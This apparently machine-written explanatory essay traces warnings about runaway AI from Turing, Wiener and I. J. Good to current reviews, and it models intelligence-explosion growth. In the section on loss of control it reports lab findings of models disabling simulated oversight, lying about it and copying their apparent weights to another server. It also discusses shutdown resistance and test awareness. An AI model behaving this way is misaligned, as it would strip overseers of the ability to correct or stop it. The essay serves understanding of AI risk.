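# Warnings of runaway artificial intelligence, and how governments and the public received them

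## What runaway AI is, and what it means to heed a warning

Runaway artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that acts, or improves itself, in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Scientists have warned of it since 1951. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised the concern and that recent advances in AI have revived it. The three men helped to found computing and the study of automatic control. People who tell this history often add that governments and the public ignored the warnings. Testing that claim requires defining what kind of machine the warnings concern, what might go wrong with it, and what would count as having listened.

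### How a model comes to behave as it does

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write prose, produce computer code and answer chemistry questions, whereas a narrow system does one task, such as playing chess or ranking search results.

The developer of a frontier model trains it instead of writing out its rules, as an engineer would for ordinary software. The developer sets up a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units, and a training procedure sets the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the task is usually to predict the next word, and when the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. Pre-training takes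 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer, or that a checker can confirm as correct, and penalise the rest.

Developers choose the data, the objective and the rewards, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and researchers often cannot trace why a given input leads to a given output. A system can therefore behave in ways its developers did not intend, and they may discover this late. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. In another, researchers trained a system to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. Both experiments are small failures of alignment,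 which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In the first, the reward was a poor measure of the real goal, while in the second, the system learned to go to the spot rather than to the coin.

An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits for the user. Developers build an agent by connecting a model to software that gives it a goal, carries out the actions it selects and feeds back the results so that it can plan the next step. This matters for safety because a person no longer reads each output before it has an effect.

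### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Public debate about AI tends to mix up several dangers that call for different remedies. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by generating scam messages or malicious code. In an accident, the system causes harm that nobody intended, for instance by giving false medical advice, and people can find the fault, switch the system off and repair it. Warnings of runaway AI describe loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and control is very hard or impossible to regain. Switching the system off then no longer works, or no longer helps.

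The categories of AI risk overlap. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, but note that someone could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), divides the sources of catastrophe into malicious use, an AI race, organisational failings and rogue AIs. A race between companies or armies is distinct from loss of control but could make it more likely if competitors cut back on safety work to keep up.

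Bengio and colleagues argue that people would permanently lose control of an AI system only if three conditions held together. The system would have to be able to hide what it does, carry out long plans and resist countermeasures. It would also have to tend to use those abilities against people's intentions. And people would have to deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access and permissions to do harm. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to do so than a system that can rent cloud computers.

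The usual explanation for why a machine would have such a tendency if nobody gave it one is that it develops instrumental goals. These are goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, that help with almost any other aim. A system firmly pursuing a harmless objective might resist shutdown simply because shutdown would leave the objective unmet. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a fully aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too if the safeguards around it are strong enough. A model's misbehavior is therefore evidence about its alignment, and becomes evidence about control only if people fail to stop it.

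Definitions of loss of control differ on how severe or lasting it must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not require the loss to be lasting. Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They also describe other researchers' scale, which runs from "deviation" (mild and easy to interrupt) through "bounded" loss of control (severe but still possible to interrupt) to "strict" loss of control (severe and hard to interrupt). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports no common, clear definition in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. So if an agent ignores its instructions for an hour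 and an engineer then shuts it down, some people may say that loss of control has already happened, while those who reserve the term for something irreversible may call it a fault that was repaired.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later produced false statements about it. In at least one study, researchers presented files as a model's own weights, and the model copied them to a new server. But Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, because agents lost track of what they were doing on long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. They based that judgement on evidence published before December 2025.

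Uuk and colleagues examined 19 experimental studies of models released up to mid-2025. They asked whether each test measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole ability in question, and whether the result would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last question. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The grade is modest even though, as they acknowledge, their selection probably favours studies with striking positive results. Some of the missing evidence may be impossible to gather responsibly, since nobody should release a dangerous system to find out whether it escapes. Bengio and colleagues find that leading models are starting to recognise reliably when they are under test. Uuk and colleagues are inclined to disagree, mainly because the study with the soundest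 methods found evidence against it, while the two studies that suggest otherwise cannot separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Newer models have since overtaken the ones described in both reviews.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death, though laws set their own thresholds. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose an AI system that runs a country's electricity grid cuts the power in midwinter, engineers cannot regain access for weeks, and tens of thousands of people die. That would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. If AI systems came to make every important decision and people never regained control, it would be an existential disaster even if nobody died at the time, because the loss would be permanent.

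Risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an event that kills ten million people has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths, while an even chance of one that kills a thousand has an expected toll of 500. So a person can think a catastrophe unlikely and still want governments to act on it, and someone who calls disaster improbable in a survey or a speech may still be worried about it.

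The calculation requires a probability, though, and loss of control has no track record from which to estimate one. Acting also has drawbacks. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they move early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Someone can therefore take the risk seriously and still oppose a particular law.

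Experts disagree sharply about how seriously to take the risk of losing control of AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the problem has no long-run solution. He argues that permanently controlling a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task, would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or more while the system rewrites itself, and that people would get no second chance after an existential failure. Hendrycks also treats rogue AI as a main source of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls such dangers overstated. He expects gradual development with countermeasures at each step, breakthroughs that spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and personal AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile systems. Other sceptics doubt that AI will ever acquire the necessary abilities,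 or regard talk of extinction as a distraction from lost jobs and misinformation. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests, including LeCun and Yampolskiy, made on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. The two men agree about the present state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample of the field, but across the collection's 209 conclusions about existential risk, the sides also differed mainly over forecasts and causes, and much less over values.

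### Four tests of a heeded warning

Researchers who study warnings of war have met the same difficulty with the word "ignored". Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask why officials notice and largely accept some warnings while they overlook others, disbelieve them or fail to act on them. Those are different failures. "Heeded" is clearer when it breaks down into four tests:

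- **Noticed:** the people with power to act knew of the warning.
- **Accepted:** they believed that the danger was real, or real enough to matter.
- **Acted on:** they did something because of it, such as passing a law or paying for research.
- **Acted on enough:** what they did changed the danger.

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded much of New Orleans in 2005, shows how much the answers can differ. Officials had noticed the danger. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a congressional investigation, said it was well known and repeatedly documented that a severe hurricane could push water over the city's levees or break them. Officials had also accepted the danger. The Army Corps of Engineers had kept a written plan for years for draining the city after such a flood, and as Katrina approached, the governor and the mayor issued dire warnings.

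They had also acted. Congress first authorised the hurricane protection project for the area in 1965, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. After Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city in 1998, local planners asked for federal money to rehearse a direct hit. The writer Boris Fishman reports that the money took five years to arrive, and that the rehearsal, which used an invented storm named Hurricane Pam, began in 2004. But the levees were not built to survive the most severe hurricanes, and Katrina breached them. *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, concluded that long-term and short-term warnings had gone unheeded. That is fair if "heeded" means acted on enough. Taking it to mean that nobody had listened would be inaccurate, and would probably lead to the wrong lesson about what to fix.

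### Why an ignored warning may still be wrong

The warnings about New Orleans are easier to judge because the hurricane came. Most warnings of runaway AI concern an event that has not happened, and the public response to them is not evidence of whether they are true. A government loses nothing by ignoring a false warning, but if it heeds one, it spends money and holds back useful work because of a danger that never existed. If it heeds a true warning and prevents the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm afterward.

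Hindsight also distorts the record. After a disaster, journalists and inquiries look for people who foresaw it and usually find some, but few people count the predictions of disasters that never came. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) describes how Christoph Meyer, who led the research on warnings of war, came to doubt the familiar story of officials ignoring excellent warnings. He asked whether earlier writers had overrated the warnings and underrated how hard it is for decision-makers to know whom to believe.

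A warning is vindicated when the event occurs for roughly the reason the warner gave. A warning may also be only partly right, as when a scientist correctly predicts how capable machines will become but is wrong about what they will do. Before the event itself, there can be a warning shot, which is a limited real incident that people take as evidence that a much larger one is possible. Such an incident proves that the small failure can happen, but not that it could grow into a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence still insufficient to tell whether today's AI capabilities and tendencies would scale up in that way.

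## Norbert Wiener's warning of 1959 and Arthur Samuel's refutation

On 15 May 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a radio talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?". The BBC had invited five computing pioneers to explain their new machines that spring. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that most of them assured listeners that the machines were not the "electronic brains" described in newspapers. Turing thought "brain" was a reasonable word for what a computer might become. He expected that by the end of the century someone could program a machine whose typed answers people could hardly tell from a man's.

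Three of the speakers discussed a remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Douglas Hartree agreed with her and Max Newman had doubts. Turing rejected the usual reading of the remark, saying that a machine does only what people order it to do, but that people need not know the consequences of their orders. Wiener and Samuel disagreed over much the same point nine years later.

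Turing also considered what would follow if machines came to think better than people. He said in the broadcast that we might keep them subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, but that as a species we would still feel humbled. He thought the danger was remote but close enough to cause anxiety. In another 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 satire *Erewhon*. According to Time's *The Mind in the Machine*, the citizens in Butler's book abandon their mechanical inventions in a museum because they believe the machines would swallow up their souls. Turing's tone was dry, and he did not call for any action.

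Few people heard him. Jones estimates that a typical broadcast on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow service, drew around 90,000 listeners, though academics and artists made up an unusually large share of them. The one review Jones found was by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine, which he thought was a misuse of words, but it did not frighten him.

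### How Wiener's argument works

Norbert Wiener was far more alarmed. He taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In 1949 an editor at *The New York Times* asked him to describe the coming machine age. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, a sceptical account of the episode, quotes his prediction that machines would do whatever people asked of them "and not what we ought to ask". The editor turned down two drafts, and Wiener gave up on the article.

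Wiener returned to the subject on 27 December 1959, in a lecture in Chicago to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Science* printed a version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He opened by entirely rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, from which many concluded that people could always step in and change its course. He argued that machines could get past some of their designers' limitations, and could be both effective and dangerous as a result.

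His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each legal move by multiplying features of the resulting position, such as the lead in pieces and the freedom to move, by weights and adding the results. It then plays the move with the highest total. If a piece is worth 3 points and each available move is worth 1, a capture that removes two available moves scores 3 − 2 = 1. A move that captures nothing but adds two available moves scores 2, so the program plays that one.

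A learning program also stops from time to time to review its past games and work out which weights would have best fitted the games it won. If it raises the value of a piece from 3 to 5, the capture now scores 5 − 2 = 3 and the program takes the piece. The programmer wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights but did not choose the new number. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines were markedly better players than their programmers. He concluded that they had escaped "the completely effective control" of their makers.

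That phrase does not mean that people had lost control in the sense of being hardly able to reverse the situation. Samuel could not foresee his program's moves, but he could stop it whenever he liked. Wiener also conceded that the machines were clumsy at finishing a game of checkers and played only fair amateur chess.

Wiener next argued that a machine need not be cleverer than people to get ahead of them, because it can finish a task long before anyone understands its method. People can still criticise what the machine does, but their criticism may come too late to matter. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react. He wanted people's understanding of their machines to improve as quickly as the machines' performance.

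Being able to stop a machine is not enough, since someone must also know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but no longer signal where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand up. Similarly, an operator who has an off switch but does not know what the machine is doing "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

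Wiener then asked what happens when such a machine has the wrong aim. He imagined a bottle factory whose owner wants profit but programs it for maximum productivity. The factory works as programmed, making bottles until the unsold stock bankrupts him. Only then does he learn that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's graver example was a machine trained on war games. He thought it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a game with rules for deciding who wins. If those rules differed from what a country actually wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

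Wiener compared both cases to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

The bottle factory would count as an accident today, because its owner loses money but can still switch off the machines and start again. The war game better illustrates runaway AI, since nobody can recall the missiles. Neither example requires a machine that resists being switched off. Later writers used the theory of instrumental goals to explain why a machine might resist, and in 1965 I. J. Good added the idea of machines that improve themselves.

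Wiener touched on rebellion in a passage on slavery. He wrote that a master wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that as machines improved, the takeover Butler had foreseen would come nearer. This is the weakest part of the article, because slaves resist out of interests of their own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program has any.

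### Samuel's reply and what it leaves standing

Samuel, who wrote the program, thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. *Science* published his refutation on 16 September 1960. In a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, except in rare malfunctions, puts out nothing "which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He said that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

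Four years later, Samuel explained the program's victories to the journalist Gilbert Burck. Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel had written one routine to store past positions and their outcomes, and another to improve how the program appraised positions. Samuel said the program beat him without using any knowledge unavailable to people. It had a perfect memory and could carry out in seconds a plodding analysis that would take a man years. He expected people to write programs that would modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he thought people would stay on top, because somebody would have to show the machines how, and that would require people to understand more than ever.

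The reply works against Butler and against Wiener's passage on slavery. If the fear is that computers will come to resent their owners, it is fair to answer that nobody has given them the capacity for resentment. Wiener had once said much the same. Commenting on an older essay of Wiener's in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes him as saying in 1952 that the machine's dangers were not those of "an independent will" but of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Samuel thought that conclusion still valid.

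Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's war game example, however, because the example does not depend on the machine having a will. Suppose a programmer tells the machine to win on points, and the machine works out that sacrificing the country wins the most points. The sacrifice is then a subsidiary intention in exactly Samuel's sense, and the country is lost because the machine followed its instructions. A machine that only carries out instructions is reassuring if the instructions are right, but Wiener's complaint was that people often get them wrong.

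Learned behaviour is also a problem for the claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in. The claim is true in the sense that the program, its data and the record of its games determine every move. But people found it comforting because they took it to mean that a programmer knows what the machine will do, and Samuel's own program had shown this to be false. Turing had distinguished the two meanings in 1951. Samuel's explanation of why he lost even supports Wiener's warning, because if a person needs years to follow what the machine worked out in seconds, nobody can check its reasoning before it acts.

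Samuel's best argument was that building a capable machine requires understanding it, so control should grow along with capability. This was reasonable in 1960, when a programmer had to spell out every routine, but developers can train frontier AI without understanding how it works. The experiment in which human feedback made AI systems more convincing but not more accurate is an example of the bottle factory's mistake on a small scale. Samuel's main reason for thinking that such mistakes could not grow into a catastrophe therefore no longer holds, although this does not prove that they will.

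Samuel was more convincing about the machines of his own day. His program's fame rested largely on one game it won against Robert Nealey in 1962, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says that people later exaggerated the achievement. In 1981, Samuel accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified", since computers had done a great deal of good. That judgment is hard to dispute for the two decades after Wiener's warning. But Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had once thought computers would always be severely limited, and that they had far outgrown those limits. Wiener's argument concerned what happens as machines become faster and more capable, so twenty uneventful years with weak machines are only modest evidence against it.

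### What the press and governments took up

Newspapers covered Wiener's lecture and, as Pessimists Archive reports, presented him as a better-educated Samuel Butler. They also printed the opposing view. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a newspaper page from 1960 with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". IBM sold computers, so its experts had an interest in saying this, but that does not weaken Samuel's argument. Samuel (1962) maintained his position in *Artificial Intelligence*, telling an audience of social scientists that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

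Wiener was still making his case in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, less than a month before he died. He called the idea of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to "leave it all to 'Tin Mike'", his name for the machine. He said the danger was intellectual laziness, and that if people let machines become smarter than they were, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He thought people used computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases.

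Wiener repeated the warning about war games and added that there were no experts in atomic war, because nobody had experience of it. When the magazine asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he replied, "If we let them". He wanted systems that would show people what would happen if they pushed the button, and tell them when not to. He said that knowledge of computers was irreversible, but that people had held back advances before and need not use a new weapon at once. The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, whether anyone should halt the technology. Fano compared halting it to stopping a river on its way to the sea, and recommended dams and waterworks to control the flow.

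Burck's article, published in *Fortune* that October, described three public fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to put most people in a humiliating position, and that their neat answers would tempt people to hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. On the third, he cited David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had warned in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make a judgement.

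Burck called their case one-sided and said that it rested on "supposition and extrapolation", though he allowed that only fools would ignore it. He thought that people were unlikely to miss a danger about which others had already warned them, which rather assumes what he needed to show. He also argued that a company that let a computer do its thinking would lose out to smarter competitors. That is a good answer to the bottle factory example, where the company would lose business and other owners would learn from its mistake, but a nuclear war would leave no such chance to learn. Burck reported that military and computer experts were already studying the problems caused by the machines' speed, but gave no details of what they did about them. People close to the weapons had apparently noticed at least this part of the warning.

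The idea of machines beyond control also spread widely outside the laboratories. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats Wiener's article as a symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines, and places it alongside films such as *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In *Colossus* (1970), an American defence computer escapes its designer's control and enslaves humanity. Such films suggest that audiences were willing to be frightened by the idea, but they do not show that anyone expected it to happen.

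Politicians were mostly concerned with jobs. By Hong's figures, American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 a decade later. Unemployment stayed at or above 5 per cent from 1957 until the mid-1960s, and economists argued over whether to blame automation or weak demand. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes a union campaign for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, and proposals for job training and aid to distressed areas. Congress legislated for the training and aid in the Area Redevelopment Act of 1961 and the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962.

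In 1964 a group of 34 prominent intellectuals signed *The Triple Revolution*, a manifesto mainly about automation and unemployment. The conservative journal Modern Age counted more than 500 American newspapers and magazines that discussed it. Wiener had also helped to start this debate. He wrote in *God and Golem, Inc*, his last book on the subject, that unemployment from automation was no longer a matter of conjecture.

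Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 to study how technological change affected production and employment, and which unmet community needs new technology might serve. The commission reported in 1966. Congress had asked how to share the benefits of machines and cushion their effects, not how to keep control of them, though individual commission members may have discussed Wiener's worry. Wiener had also given legislators little to work with, since his article in *Science* proposed no law, agency or test and mainly asked scientists to think harder about where their work might lead. Shortly before the 1964 interview, he received the National Medal of Science at the White House for his achievements in mathematics and biology.

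## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion of 1965

Samuel had assumed that people would always have to show machines how to design better ones. The British mathematician Irving John Good considered what would happen if machines could do this without being shown. Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he helped to build and run some of the first electronic computers. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men discussed intelligent machines there. In 1960 IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns. He came to think that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

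Good worked on his idea for several years. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) dates the first version to 1959. In a later version, Good (1962) suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard and could not play draughts. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage, he wrote, science would develop explosively.

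The best-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. According to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, it grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the text in May 1964. Most of its chapters concern memory, meaning and assemblies of brain cells, and the argument that made it famous takes up a few sentences near the beginning.

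### The argument and its missing premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is close to what people now call superintelligence. His argument runs as follows:

1. If people can build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they can probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.
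2. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

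Good made the claim about cost in reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought Bowden had overlooked what a slightly more expensive one could do.

Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines follows from his definition, since a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual task also surpasses them at engineering. But Good compared the machine with any one person, and building a modern computer takes a large organisation. A machine could be cleverer than any engineer in a company and still get less done than all of them combined, at least until people ran many copies of it.

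The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because each machine could design a better one without causing an explosion. If the first machine improved on its designers by 10 points on some scale of ability, the second added 5 points, the third added 2.5, and each later gain was half the previous one, the total gain would never reach 20 points. Good needed a further premise about how large the later improvements would be.

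The philosopher David Chalmers later proposed one, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed out that Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, but he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. Both replies seem right. One example cannot establish that the gains would stay proportionate over many rounds of improvement.

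Researchers now call the process Good described recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. It becomes an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up with each round. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, notes that some people speak of recursive self-improvement whenever AI contributes to its own development, while others reserve the term for fully autonomous or ever-faster growth. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether it has begun.

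### From survival to extinction

Good's paper, which he did not write mainly as a warning, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In Barrat's reading, Good thought people faced so many complex problems, such as the nuclear arms race and pollution, that only better thinking could save them. A government that took his advice in 1965 would have tried to build the machine sooner.

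Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Nobody did, which counts against his judgment of how hard the machine would be to build but doesn't settle what would happen if someone built one.

Good's warning is the condition that the machine be docile. Writers often omit this condition. The website organism.earth ends the sentence just before it, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted it in full in his essay *The coming technological singularity*. Good gave no method for keeping control and expected the machine to supply one. This reasoning is circular, because people would have to trust the machine's advice about control before they knew how to control it.

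Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast machines would improve, and a very capable machine might still be obedient. Nick Bostrom and others later explained why it might resist control. But speed alone makes Wiener's problem worse, because people's understanding would have to keep up with machines that improved faster and faster. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

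Good later became much more pessimistic. In 1998 he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society and submitted a short third-person autobiography. In it he wrote that his sentence about survival dated from the Cold War, and that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

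Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, after Good died, and believes she was probably the only other person who had known of it. The biography is good evidence that Good changed his mind, but the only reason it gives is competition between countries, and it adds nothing to the argument about machines. The warning went unheeded because the people with power to act had no chance to notice it.

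### The argument as a growth model

Economists have since replaced Good's "unquestionably" with a measurable condition. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes two opposing effects. AI that does research speeds up progress, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

In a simple model, the monthly percentage growth in AI capability, A, is proportional to A^(p − b), where p measures how much the extra research effort from more capable AI helps and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p, and the harder problems divide it by 2^b. If p is 0.5 and b is 0.3, progress becomes 1.41 / 1.23 ≈ 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. The growth rate rises whenever p exceeds b.

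The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months and p − b stays the same throughout.

| p − b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 42 months | 20 years |

When p − b is 0.2, the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 10.4 and the third 9.1. Each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many of them would take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. In theory, capability becomes infinite in just under eight years. Thorstad describes a steeper curve of the same kind from Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

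No real quantity becomes infinite, so something must break the pattern before the 93 months are up. The first 18 doublings would take about 85 months, and the next would have to take less than a month, but developers now need weeks or months for pre-training alone. Chips and power stations take even longer to build. As such limits take effect, p falls or b rises, and the explosion slows to ordinary growth. The model therefore cannot predict how far AI would get, and it is more useful to ask how many fast doublings could happen before the limits took hold.

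The history of population forecasts is a reason for caution about extrapolating from past growth. A well-known model from 1960 closely fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and Thorstad notes that demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

When p − b is −0.2, each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion. But capability still grows a thousandfold in 20 years. Someone who is sure Good was wrong about the explosion may therefore still expect machines far more capable than today's. The main difference would be that people have more time to prepare for them.

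Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the same condition from a more detailed model. They ask whether AI progress would speed up if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In reality, staff at leading AI companies has roughly doubled or tripled each year, and the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. Fast progress therefore does not prove that p exceeds b, because a company can also speed up by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

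### Objections to the explosion

Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects to the prediction that explosive growth will follow, which he considers extraordinary and thinks needs unusually strong evidence. How strong the evidence must be depends on the growth predicted. Thorstad disputes a sustained explosion that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that defends the idea against its recent critics, describes only a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This weaker prediction is easier to believe, and the progress it describes might still be too fast for safety researchers or legislators to keep up with.

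Thorstad's main argument is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, and companies made up for it by greatly increasing staff and spending. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

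He is right that b is greater than zero, and most defenders of the explosion agree, but an explosion requires only that p be larger than b. Faster chips did not do semiconductor research themselves, so companies had to find additional researchers elsewhere. If AI can do AI research, each improvement also supplies more research effort. The drug and chip figures therefore show how strongly difficulty can hold progress back, but leave out the added research effort that is supposed to overcome it. The historical record still counts somewhat against Good. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies finding that progress in software and AI methods would not have sustained itself without this additional help.

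A second objection is that research can go no faster than its slowest part. Suppose researchers spend 90 days of a 100-day project thinking and programming, and 10 days waiting for experiments to run. AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would cut the project to 10 days, but greater intelligence would not shorten it further unless someone also sped up the experiments. AI research requires many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of its models.

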